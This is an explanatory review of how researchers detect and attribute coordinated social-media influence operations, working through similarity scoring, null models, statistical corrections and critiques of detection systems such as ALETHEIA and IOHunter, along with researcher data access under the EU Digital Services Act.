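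Interaction ties can suggest connections that do not exist. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported deliberate, strategic interaction among the operations of thirteen states. They had counted how often one state's accounts retweeted, quoted, answered or mentioned another's. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, returned to the claim with a comparison group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. They gave each user i a score for engagement with the accounts of another country c:

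score = (S / Sᵢ) × (S / P)

Here S is the number of times the user retweeted that country's accounts, Sᵢ is the user's total number of retweets, and P is the number of original posts by those accounts. A user who made 50 retweets, ten of them from accounts that wrote 200 original posts in total, scores 10/50 × 10/200 = 0.01. A user who made 5,000 retweets, ten of them from accounts that wrote 20,000 original posts in total, scores 0.000001.

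Qatar's operations and those of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed close in the state-level totals, even after an adjustment for how active each state's accounts were. But when their retweets of each other were tested against those of ordinary users, the p-value was 0.49, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme about half the time. Pantè and colleagues ran 197 tests, covering both interaction and co-action ties, and found no significant connection between any two states, so the comparison group mattered more here than the choice of tie.

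Interaction ties are still worth recording, since they helped OpenAI in the "Tech and Tariffs" case. But an operator can easily avoid them, whereas a campaign has to push some message, link or hashtag through more than one account. The operator can still make those shared actions less distinctive by varying the wording and spreading the posts over several days.

### From a list of posts to a similarity score

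*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a general way to build a co-action graph and applies it to cases including American elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency promotion. The method starts with a table that has a row for each account and a column for each action, such as sharing a particular link. In *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media*, Weber and Neumann (2021) choose the actions to suit the strategy they are looking for. For example, reposts will reveal a campaign that boosts other people's posts but not one that floods a hashtag.

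The analyst also has to decide when two actions count as the same. Pantè and colleagues treated two links as a match if they led to the same website, which is a loose standard when the website is a national newspaper. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) compared full addresses after removing everything after the question mark, which often contains only tracking codes. Videos are harder to match. In *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods*, Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2025) found TikTok accounts that posted the same political clip on one side of a split screen, with unrelated attention-grabbing footage on the other. A program that looks for identical files would miss these matches.

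Next, the analyst gives popular actions less weight. Silva and colleagues use the formula

weight = ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that performed the action. The table shows three invented accounts on a platform of 100,000.

| | Newspaper story | Local story | Obscure blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that shared it | 50,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Weight | 1.10 | 4.62 | 9.90 |
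| Account A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Account B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Account C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To compare two accounts, the analyst multiplies each entry by its weight and computes the cosine similarity of the two rows. This is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity ranges from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that do the same things in the same proportions.

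Without weights, B's similarity to both A and C is 0.82, because it shares two links with each. With weights, B's similarity to A rises to 0.91, because they share the obscure blog post, and its similarity to C falls to 0.43. A and C share only the newspaper story, and their similarity drops from 0.50 to 0.03.

Dividing by the lengths of the rows also corrects for how much each account posts. If every post contains a different link and all links have equal weight, the cosine is simply

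matches / √(posts by the first account × posts by the second)

Two small accounts with 40 and 90 posts and 12 matches score 12/√(40 × 90) = 0.20. Two news accounts with 1,000 and 1,440 posts and 60 matches score 60/√(1,000 × 1,440) = 0.05. A raw count would have given the news accounts a score five times as high as the small accounts, although they have much less in common relative to how much they post. The Jaccard score, which divides the matches by the number of different links that either account posted, also ranks the small accounts higher, at 0.10 versus 0.025.

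### How close in time

Two accounts that post the same link three weeks apart probably have less in common than two that post it within ten seconds of each other. Most methods therefore count a match only inside a time window, but researchers have used windows from one second to several weeks.

Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested time windows from ten seconds to one day on reposts in 14 known campaigns. Short windows often isolated groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts. In the campaigns from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and from Ghana and Nigeria, groups with a majority of campaign accounts appeared in more than 80% of the short windows. In the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones, the short windows almost never contained such a group. Longer windows detected slower campaigns but included more ordinary users. An investigator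 does not know an unfamiliar operator's pace, so it seems sensible to try several windows and to distrust a group that appears in only one.

Pacheco and colleagues used 30-minute blocks in one version of their method. Fixed blocks can separate posts made close together, such as at 10:29 and 10:31. Overlapping windows are the obvious fix. Panayiotou and colleagues found that overlap made little difference, but their method already merged each window with the next, which may have solved most of the problem.

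Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, don't use a time window. Whenever one account in a pair acts on an item, they measure the time until the other next acts on it. They average these intervals in both directions and check whether the average is shorter than expected by chance, though the analyst must still define what chance would produce.

### Which matches chance can explain

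At this stage, most pairs of accounts with any tie are innocent. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the most similar 0.5% to 1% of ties in some of their cases. This is a practical way to shorten the list, but because it keeps a fixed share of ties, it flags some pairs even on a platform with no hidden operators. They also found false positives caused by popular memes and by website share buttons, which generate the same post for every reader who clicks.

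A null model is a description of what the data would look like without coordination. Silva and colleagues keep the number of actions by each account and the popularity of each item, but shuffle who used what. They generate 100,000 random similarities for accounts with the same activity levels as the pair in question, and calculate

p = (1 + b) / (1 + 100,000)

where b is the number of random similarities at least as high as the real one.

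Busy accounts often looked very similar by chance, even though cosine similarity already divides by volume. For hashtags in a Cuban operation, the median similarity under the null model was about 0.2 for two accounts with ten uses each and above 0.9 for two accounts with 500. Two real pairs both had a similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed cut-off would have treated them the same. But the quieter pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the busier pair had one above 0.9, which means its accounts were less alike than most random pairs with the same level of activity.

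Comparing accounts requires enough data on each one, so Silva and colleagues kept only accounts with at least ten relevant posts and ten sufficiently common items. In one Chinese operation, only 124 of the 699 known accounts met these conditions for any type of action. An operator who posts only a few times from each account may keep most accounts out of the graph.

The number of pairs creates a further problem. Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2011), in *Statistically Validated Networks in Bipartite Complex Systems*, calculate the probability of shared items directly, without shuffling. Suppose two accounts each pick 20 of 1,000 links at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability that they have exactly k links in common is

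P(k) = C(20, k) × C(980, 20 − k) / C(1000, 20)

On average they would share 0.4 links, and the probability of sharing six or more is about nine in ten million. Even so, sharing six links doesn't prove that they are working together. The invented platform with 100,000 accounts has 5.0 billion pairs, so if everyone picked links this way, about 4,600 pairs would share six or more by luck, nearly as many as the 4,900 pairs that do have a common operator.

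| Links in common | Probability for one pair | Expected coincidences among 5.0 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 9.3 in 10 million | 4,600 |
| 7 or more | 2.7 in 100 million | 130 |
| 8 or more | 5.8 in 10 billion | 3 |
| 9 or more | 9.5 in a trillion | 0.05 |

Tumminello and colleagues use two corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes one in 100 billion, so a pair needs nine shared links. This makes even one false tie unlikely, but it discards every real pair with six, seven or eight shared links.

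The false discovery rate correction is instead meant to keep false ties to a small share of the accepted ties. The analyst sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is no greater than (k/m) × 5%. If all 4,900 real pairs share at least seven links, then about 5,030 pairs do, including the 130 coincidences. The limit for k = 5,030 is five in 100 million. A pair needs at least seven shared links to pass, and fewer than 3% of the accepted ties are false.

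The choice of correction affects how many ties remain in real data. Tumminello and colleagues compared 66 organisms by the protein families they share. Every pair shared at least one family, so the unfiltered graph contained all 2,145 possible ties. The Bonferroni correction kept 216 ties, and the false discovery rate correction kept 369. The groups that remained matched known biological lineages.

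Silva and colleagues do not correct for the number of pairs, and they warn that their combined scores are not true p-values. With 100,000 random draws, the smallest p-value they can obtain from one type of action is about one in 100,000. Among 5.0 billion unrelated pairs, up to 50,000 could get a p-value that small by chance. The scores are therefore better for deciding which accounts to investigate first than for concluding that two accounts belong together.

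Combining several types of action can improve detection somewhat. Silva and colleagues multiplied the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results across all of an account's partners. This gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.75 for identifying campaign accounts in nine operations, slightly better than using only the single most suspicious match. The results ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34, which is worse than chance, for an Iranian one.

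Iannucci and colleagues show that, in theory, combining M equally informative and independent types of action reduces the signal needed in each by a factor of √M, so four types would halve it. The gain in their data was smaller. They examined seven types, but a typical pair of accounts shared items in only one or two, and different parts of an operation often used different types.

### Shared news and shared politics

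These calculations wrongly assume that unrelated people choose links independently from the same pool. Supporters of one party read the same websites, follow the same politicians and react to the same scandals, so many of their choices have common causes other than an operator.

Suppose instead that 10,000 of the accounts belong to supporters of one party, who each pick their 20 links from only 100 that circulate among them. Any two of these accounts would share four links on average, with a 17% chance of sharing six or more. About 8.6 million of their roughly 50 million pairs would pass the six-link test. Even the strict threshold of nine would let through around 200,000 pairs of people who don't know each other.

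An analyst can build some innocent causes into the null model. Iannucci and colleagues compared four models of timing on 26 known operations. They built about 200 graphs, most covering one operation and one type of action, and calculated how many had a campaign signal strong enough that a fast algorithm should detect it.

| Timing that the model treats as innocent | Graphs where detection should be easy |
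|---|---|
| Activity at any time in the period covered | 84% |
| Activity at any time while the account was in use | 81% |
| The account's own daily and weekly rhythm | 54% |
| The burst of interest in each item | 36% |

The operations were the same in each row, so much of the apparent coordination depended on what the researchers counted as chance. None of the models accounted for both daily rhythms and viral items. A stricter model can also make real coordination look like chance. For example, if only two accounts shared an obscure link, the model based on bursts of interest estimates the normal pattern for that link from those two posts, so they can't appear unusual. This conflicts with the weighting step, which counts rare links as the most informative.

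A tight cluster in the finished graph does not prove that its accounts belong to an operation either. Iannucci and colleagues found clusters denser than chance in almost every graph, but in many of them the cluster was not the operation. When they combined all types of action, the clusters consisted mostly of ordinary accounts, with a median precision between 4% and 22% depending on the model.

The best protection against false positives is to compare the suspects with people in the same debate. Schoch and colleagues compared campaign accounts with ordinary users from the same country who used the same hashtags on the same days and were similarly active. They also examined a German campaign whose participants encouraged each other to get vaccinated against Covid-19. These participants co-tweeted and co-retweeted about as rarely as random users, probably because they wrote their own messages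 and posted when it suited them. An organised protest that gives its members a text and a time to post it might look much more like an influence operation. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) warn in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* that such false positives can silence activists.

### Who can see which ties

Some records are much better evidence of a common operator than any public post. Two accounts opened on the same phone a minute apart have a much more specific connection than two that share a link, which their owners may both have seen on the news. Three groups of investigators see different parts of the evidence.

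| Investigator | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Public posts, posting times, profiles and visible reposts | Devices, internet addresses, sign-up details and prompts |
| Social media platforms | All of this on their own service, plus devices, internet addresses and sign-up details | Accounts on other services and prompts given to other companies' models |
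| AI companies | Their users' prompts, uploaded files and the text their models produced | Text from other companies' models, and often where their own models' text ended up |

Schoch and colleagues note that Twitter's statements about the campaigns it removed mention internet addresses and tips from industry partners and law enforcement. AI companies can connect users through their prompts before anything appears online, but they see no prompts if an operator runs an openly available model on its own computers. Investigators have solved several cases with such private records, though outside researchers normally have to work with co-action ties in public posts.

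Even public posts have become difficult to collect in bulk. A small sample is a poor substitute because a match is visible only if both posts are in the sample. A random 10% of posts will contain only about 1% of the matches, so two accounts with 12 matches would most likely appear to have none.

The main legal route to better data is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Paragraph 12 requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studying systemic risks in the EU. Approved researchers can also apply for non-public data. National regulators assess these applications, while the European Commission enforces the platforms' duty to comply. A platform can ask a regulator to amend a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, so it is uncertain how often researchers will get the device and sign-up records that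 would help most.

X has been the first test of these rules. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access to public data (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly and limited how much data researchers could collect. The Commission found that X's terms of service broke the law by prohibiting eligible researchers from gathering public data independently, including by scraping (copying it automatically from web pages). The Commission's detailed reasoning came out in January 2026, when a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives posted a partly redacted copy on X and called it a censorship decision (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article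 40*).

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures. Its press release, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), describes the measures as an important step towards letting researchers monitor the platform. The EU's Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, had judged the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) argues that accepting the plan does not guarantee access, and wants tested rules that apply to every platform.

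In October 2026, Silva and colleagues still described data on past and current operations as extremely difficult to obtain because most platforms disclose little. Researchers therefore continue to test their graphs mainly on campaigns that Twitter identified and released data on years ago, before generative AI was widely available.

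## Predicting ties and grouping accounts by operator

After building an account graph, investigators can score pairs of accounts with fixed formulas, such as common neighbours and Adamic-Adar, or with a model trained on past campaigns. In *ALETHEIA*, Saeed, King and Huang (2025) trained a model for temporal link prediction, which forecasts new ties in a network from earlier ones. They believe they were the first to apply it to influence campaigns. Their system reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.966 on campaigns from X and Reddit. But it predicted which accounts would interact, not which ones shared an operator, and the design of the test made a high score easy to achieve.

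### How ALETHEIA forecasts a tie

The data comes from the platforms' published lists of campaign accounts. Five graphs cover campaigns on X from China, Venezuela, Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and one covers a Russian campaign on Reddit. Saeed and colleagues call the campaign accounts trolls. The other nodes are accounts that had contact with the trolls, and the ties are mainly replies, mentions and reposts.

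The system works in four steps:

1. It sorts the ties by date and divides them into weekly snapshots. With a week per snapshot, every snapshot had at least 16 ties.
2. It describes each account with a few numbers. They record whether the account is a troll, how many of its contacts that week were trolls, and how many contacts it had compared with the busiest account.
3. A graph neural network called GraphSAGE combines each account's numbers with those of its contacts. It does this twice, so information travels two steps through the graph. A recurrent neural network then processes the weekly results in order and carries information forward from earlier weeks.
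4. Each account ends up with a list of 32 numbers. The system multiplies the matching numbers of two accounts and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, x, and the system converts it into the probability that the two accounts will interact in the following week:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For example, suppose each account had only two numbers, with A at (2, 0), B at (2, 2) and C at (0, 2). The dot product of A and B is 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4, which gives a probability of 0.98. B and C also get 0.98. But A and C have a dot product of 0, which gives 0.5.

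These scores are reasonable for replies, because A and C may both reply to B but not to each other. They can't be the probabilities that two accounts share an operator, because if A and B share one with probability 0.98, and so do B and C, then A and C must share one with probability at least 0.96.

Saeed and colleagues trained the model on the first 80% of the weeks and tested it on the last 10%. For every tie that appeared in the next week, they added one random pair of accounts as a false example. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

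| Campaign | Graph network alone | With recurrent network | With recurrent network, troll-to-troll ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.681 | 0.969 | 0.851 |
| Venezuela | 0.530 | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Iran | 0.600 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| Russia | 0.504 | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| UAE | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
| Reddit | 1.000 | 1.000 | no such ties in the test |

For the Russian campaign on X, the graph network alone did no better than guessing, but adding the recurrent network made it almost perfect. An account that the trolls have mentioned for months may be absent from last week's snapshot, so the graph network alone has no record of it. The recurrent network made no useful difference for the UAE and Reddit, which had the fewest ties per week. Saeed and colleagues suggest that changes over time are more informative in busier campaigns.

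### What the 96.6% measures

The model received the troll labels as input. In a new investigation, those labels are what the investigator is trying to find.

The labels are especially helpful because the X data contained only the trolls' own posts, so every true tie includes at least one troll. Trolls make up 0.2% to 4% of the accounts in the X graphs, so a random false pair usually contains none. A rule that predicts a tie whenever a pair includes a troll would catch every true tie and accept few false pairs.

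If the false pairs came evenly from all accounts, the ROC-AUC of this rule would be 1 − q/2, where q is the share of false pairs that include a troll. The Chinese graph has 940 trolls among 376,000 accounts, so q is about 0.5% and the rule would score 0.998, higher than ALETHEIA's 0.969. Although the rule doesn't forecast anything, it would also beat ALETHEIA on the other four X campaigns, with scores from 0.961 to 0.998.

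The graph network on its own also had the labels and scored 0.504 on Russia, so having them does not guarantee a good result. The dot product may partly explain the low score. Two ordinary accounts with the same inputs get the same list of numbers, and the dot product of a list with itself is never negative, so the model cannot give such a pair a probability below 0.5. Still, a test on which such a simple rule could score 0.998 is a poor measure of what a model has learned about a campaign.

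Even a method that solved the investigator's problem would do badly on this test. Suppose one operator ran each campaign, and a detector knew exactly which accounts shared an operator. It would give every pair of trolls the same top score, so it could not rank the pairs that interacted that week above the pairs that did not. It would give every pair of a troll and an ordinary user the same lowest score, even if the troll was about to reply to that user. Its ROC-AUC would be 0.5 on both kinds of tie.

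The troll-to-troll results are the most relevant to coordination, and they average 0.916 on the five X campaigns. However, they were probably computed from very few false pairs. In the Iranian graph, 2,311 of 414,000 accounts are trolls, so about one random pair in 32,000 would consist of two trolls. The graph has around 14,000 ties per week, and an equal number of random pairs would include a false troll-to-troll pair less than once a week on average.

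The results for Iran without the recurrent network support the same conclusion. The troll-to-troll ROC-AUC was only 0.631, but the average precision was 0.986. A mediocre ranking can have such a high average precision only if nearly all the pairs on the list are true ties.

Random false pairs also make the whole test easier, because the graphs cover years of activity and many of the randomly chosen accounts had probably had no contact with the campaign for a long time. A harder test would pair a troll with an account it mentioned last month but not this week. Using equal numbers of true and false pairs, which Mattos and colleagues object to, also inflates precision.

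The campaigns' recorded activity ended by 2019, and the model was trained on earlier weeks of the same campaign it was tested on. The test therefore doesn't show whether it would work on a new campaign, or on one whose operators use generative AI. Because generative AI makes text easy to produce, an operator could have the accounts hold long conversations with each other, which would create more interaction ties between them, or have each one talk only to strangers, which would create fewer.

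Saeed and colleagues argue that operators could evade the system only by coordinating much less, which would defeat the purpose of a campaign. This is true of coordination in general, but operators can easily avoid the interaction ties used in the system's graph.

ALETHEIA's forecasts could still be useful to a platform that has already identified some of the trolls. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the platform could warn the users the trolls are likely to approach next.

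### Graphs that start from known trolls

ALETHEIA also classifies accounts as trolls or ordinary users, without receiving the labels as input. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was between 95% and 99.6% on the X campaigns. Here too, the structure of the graph may have revealed the labels.

The graph has a tie from account u to account v if v replied to, reposted or mentioned u. Because the data contains only the trolls' posts, any account with an incoming tie must be a troll. The number of incoming ties is one of the model's inputs, so the model could classify nearly every account by checking whether that number is zero.

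The Chinese graph in this experiment has 48,300 accounts and 55,700 ties. If only a small share of the accounts are trolls, the ordinary ones average about 1.2 ties each, because the graph includes them only when a troll contacts them and omits their conversations with friends. Saeed and colleagues found that tie counts contributed more to the results than any other input, which fits this explanation.

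They did add artificial ties to the ordinary accounts and report that the model still separated the trolls. This is somewhat reassuring, but the ties came from a standard formula for generating networks and may not resemble real conversations.

The Reddit result is better evidence because a public archive also supplied the ordinary users' posts. ALETHEIA's best version reached an F1 score of 96.4% there, compared with 92.7% for an earlier method that counted interactions with known trolls. One version that used only the text of the posts had a ROC-AUC of 0.507, so the relationships between accounts were far more informative than the text of their posts. But the ordinary users were in the graph because they had replied to a troll or posted something with the same title as a troll's post. A model trained on them has not learned to find a campaign among the millions of users who had no contact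 with it.

### Finding groups without labels

*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) presents a method developed at Clemson University that estimates which hidden group each account belongs to, without starting from known campaign accounts. This is much closer to the investigator's problem. The method needs only the posts on one topic and basic profile information.

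It combines two kinds of evidence. The researchers call the first kind flags, which are weak signs that an account may be fake:

- the profile has no description
- the account has posted fewer than 100 times
- it posted a text that several accounts repeated more than ten times in total
- it used an unusual app to post
- it averages more than 100 posts a day

The other evidence is the hashtags an account uses, which stand in for the stories it promotes. A topic may contain thousands of hashtags, so the method keeps the 40 whose users have flags at the most unusual rates. It also considers how many accounts each rate is based on, so a hashtag with 100 flagged users out of 200 is more suspicious than a hashtag with one out of two.

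The model then assumes that every account belongs to one of four clusters. One is very large, and its members have flags and hashtags at about the average rates. The other three are small and may have very different rates. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an account belongs to cluster c:

P(c | flags, hashtags) ∝ P(flags, hashtags | c) × P(c)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities for the four clusters add up to one.

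The figures for a Chinese campaign about Xinjiang illustrate the calculation. About 98% of the campaign accounts and 21% of the other accounts had no profile description, and 93% and 12% used the hashtag #xinjiang. If the base rate is 0.3% and the two signs are independent, an account with both has odds of

(0.003 / 0.997) × (0.98 / 0.21) × (0.93 / 0.12) = 0.11

or a probability of about 10%. Only 6% of the campaign accounts used #unhumanrightscouncil, but only 0.003% of the others did. An account with that hashtag and no description has odds of 28, or a probability of 97%. A rare hashtag can therefore be very informative about the few accounts that use it, and the full model can combine many such clues.

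Smith and colleagues tested the method on four Twitter topics that included five known campaigns: two from China on Xinjiang, one from China on Hong Kong, one from Iran on the 2020 US election, and one from Russia on Black Lives Matter. The scores in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are nearly the same as average precision.

| | Xinjiang | Hong Kong | US election | Black Lives Matter |
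|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 450,000 | 970,000 | 110,000 | 69,800 |
| Known campaign accounts | about 1,300 | 2,100 | 59 | 121 |
| Score from guessing | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Flags only | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Hashtags only | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Flags and hashtags | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Same model trained with labels | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

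These figures are more convincing than ALETHEIA's because the test kept the ordinary accounts in roughly their real proportions. On Xinjiang, the method came close to the version that had the labels. On Black Lives Matter, it was 76 times better than guessing, but an investigator would still have to check many innocent accounts. The journal version, *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2025), also reports that the method did much better than two existing unsupervised methods on all four topics.

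The evidence that the method can tell operators apart is much weaker. The clusters varied so much between runs that Smith and colleagues ran the model 20 to 40 times and averaged the probability that an account belonged to any of the small clusters. That average measures how likely an account is to be part of some campaign, but it doesn't identify which one.

They describe a single run on Xinjiang in which one small cluster matched the larger Chinese campaign and another contained all 89 accounts of the smaller campaign, with no false positives. But they chose this run because it matched the two campaigns, which an investigator who didn't already know which accounts belonged to each campaign could not have done. They acknowledge that separating campaigns with similar tactics on the same topic would take a larger and more discriminating set of flags and hashtags.

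The flags also reflect the habits of older campaigns. A language model can easily write a profile description for every account and vary the repeated posts, so two of the five flags would no longer apply.

### Campaigns that the model has not seen

Investigators may have labels from past campaigns but none from the current one. *IOHunter*, by Minici, Luceri and colleagues, tests how well a model transfers from one campaign to another.

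IOHunter uses co-action ties instead of interaction ties. Two accounts have a tie if they are similar in at least one of five ways: the links they share, their hashtags, their wording, the posts they repost, or the posts they repost within ten seconds. Combining several kinds of tie matters because campaigns operate differently. Chan reports in *Detecting Influence Campaigns on X with AI and Network Science* that Cuban and Venezuelan campaigns relied heavily on reposting the same tweets, while Russian campaigns relied on it less.

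For each account, a language model turns the posts into a list of numbers, and the system creates a second list from the account's number of ties. A component called cross-attention weights the parts of each list according to the other. A graph neural network then combines the result with information from the account's neighbours and estimates the probability that the account belongs to a campaign.

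IOHunter uses data from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, by Seckin, Pote and colleagues, which covers campaigns from six countries. The data includes posts by ordinary users, so IOHunter does not have to compare complete posting records for trolls with partial ones for ordinary users.

Minici and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for campaign accounts and ordinary accounts. They first trained and tested the model on the same country. They then trained it on five countries and tested it on the sixth. A third version also received 0.1% of the training data from the test country.

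| Test country | Campaign accounts in the data | Trained on the same country | Trained on the other five | Other five plus 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 35.7% | 98.8 | 83.9 | 89.0 |
| Cuba | 2.3% | 98.9 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| Russia | 38.4% | 92.3 | 79.8 | 85.1 |
| Venezuela | 10.6% | 99.1 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Iran | 32.2% | 96.6 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| China | 3.3% | 92.9 | 58.1 | 64.9 |

The average score falls from 96.4 to 79.3 when the model has not seen the country before. Results remain good for Cuba and Venezuela, but the score for China is 58.1, not much better than the 49 or so that would come from flagging nobody. An investigator facing an unfamiliar campaign would not know in advance which of these it resembled.

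The small amount of extra data usually helps, but the Russian result is hard to interpret. The Russian graph has 666 accounts, and 60% of them were available for training, so 0.1% of the training data is less than one account.

In *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson (2023) found almost no such drop. They removed clues specific to known campaigns, such as political news websites, and connected accounts that had shared the same link within 100 minutes. One of their graph networks had an F1 score of 91.7% when it trained and tested on operations from the same country, and 91.3% when it trained on two countries and tested on a third.

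Their comparison accounts may explain much of the difference. They included journalists, academics, media outlets and random users, many of whom would be easy to distinguish from campaign accounts. The data also had slightly more campaign accounts than ordinary ones. IOHunter's weaker results are probably a better guide to a real investigation, although three of its six graphs also contain far more campaign accounts than an investigator could expect.

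Recognising that an account belongs to a campaign does not identify its operator. IOHunter gives each account a single probability, and the data for one country can include several campaigns. Behaviour that transfers well between platforms may also be poor at separating operators. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the timing and types of actions in Twitter campaigns, then used them to find Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit. The models reached a ROC-AUC between 0.90 and 0.94 without any labels from Reddit. Most of the transfer came from the time of day when the accounts were active, but another operation kept the same working hours.

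*IO-X* (Shafin, Siddique and Carbunar, 2026) addresses detection and attribution together for operations on X that duplicate content. Copied posts are a relatively direct sign of a common source, but operators who use generative AI can avoid copying.

### From pairs to groups

An account may look normal on its own, as Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues point out in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*. An operator's accounts may stand out only when an investigator compares them with each other. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026) instead search for individual accounts with unusual timing and language in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, and report better results than earlier methods on five datasets.

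The simplest way to turn pair scores into groups is to choose a threshold, draw a tie between every two accounts whose score exceeds it, and group together all accounts connected by a chain of ties. This guarantees consistent groups, but a single false tie can merge the accounts of two different operators.

On the invented platform with four operators, each operator's 50 accounts form 1,225 pairs. A single false tie between two operators' accounts merges them into a group of 100. That group contains 2,450 pairs that share an operator and 2,500 that do not, so pairwise precision for these accounts drops from 100% to 49%. Any of the 2,500 unrelated pairs could produce the false tie. A detector that wrongly links one unrelated pair in every thousand has a 92% chance of creating at least one false tie between the two groups. If it wrongly links one in 100,000, the chance is 2.5%.

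The investigator does not need to find every true tie. Suppose a much stricter threshold finds only one in five, at random. Each account will still have about ten detected ties to others with the same operator, and the chance that any of the 50 has none is less than one in a thousand. The investigator can therefore accept low recall for pairs to get very few false ties. In practice, though, the missed ties will not be random, and the threshold may miss every tie of an account that its operator keeps separate from the rest.

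Community detection is less sensitive to a single false tie. It looks for groups with many ties inside them and few between them. One common approach compares the ties between two groups with the number expected by chance:

expected ties = d₁ × d₂ / 2m

Here d₁ and d₂ are the total numbers of tie ends in the two groups, and m is the number of ties in the whole graph. Merging two groups improves the grouping if they have more ties between them than expected.

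If two operators have 50 accounts each, with every tie present within each set and one false tie between the sets, each set has 2 × 1,225 + 1 = 2,451 tie ends. In a graph with 10,000 ties, the expected number of ties between the sets is about 300, far more than the one present, so the groups stay separate.

Small groups are more likely to be merged by mistake. Suppose two sets of five accounts each have ten internal ties, and one false tie connects them. Each set then has 21 tie ends, so the expected number of ties between them in the same graph is 21 × 21 / 20,000 = 0.02. The one false tie is well above that, so the method merges the sets. It would keep them apart in a graph with fewer than about 220 ties. The result for a small operator can therefore depend on how many unrelated accounts the investigator has collected.

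Another option is to remove accounts instead of ties. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, found that the usual ways of filtering a graph do not consistently identify campaign accounts. They kept only the accounts with high eigenvector centrality, which means accounts with ties to others that are themselves central. When Minici and colleagues tested this method, its macro-F1 was 95 for Venezuela but only 58 for Cuba. Central accounts may belong to the largest operator, to several operators or to a politician's most active fans, so a further step has to separate these groups.

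### Why a group may not match an operator

Even a method that groups similar accounts perfectly could split one operator's accounts into several groups. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (Kong, Calderon and colleagues, 2022) found clusters of Russian-backed accounts that seemed to become active at the same time to push particular stories. An operator may assign different stories to different teams, or build an audience with accounts that avoid politics. Tian and Rizoiu note that the accounts Reddit linked to the Internet Research Agency posted most often in r/funny, a community for jokes. Those accounts would have had little in common with the agency's Facebook pages about Texas and Islam.

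The way investigators collect data can also hide most of an operation. Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) reports that an internal investigation at X found a network of around 200,000 fake accounts, of which 200 posted to influence debates about American AI. An outside researcher who collected only posts about AI would have seen at most one in a thousand of the accounts. The rest might have appeared as separate groups in studies of other topics, with nothing to connect them.

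Accounts run by different operators can also be grouped together. Smith and colleagues mention that Russia and Iran both ran accounts posing as Black Lives Matter supporters in 2017. Such accounts could easily share hashtags, links and slogans, because both operators were imitating the same movement. A graph based on that shared content might combine them, while one based on office hours or posting software might keep them apart.

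Contractors can make it unclear how accounts should be grouped by operator. DomainTools, an internet security company, describes two Russian firms that appear to have worked on the Doppelgänger campaign. The Social Design Agency seems to have planned the campaign and its stories, while Structura is associated with the technical systems for publishing and spreading them. If each firm controlled some of the accounts, an investigator could reasonably group them all under one operation or divide them between two operators. The firms' client would be a third party that might never use any of the accounts.

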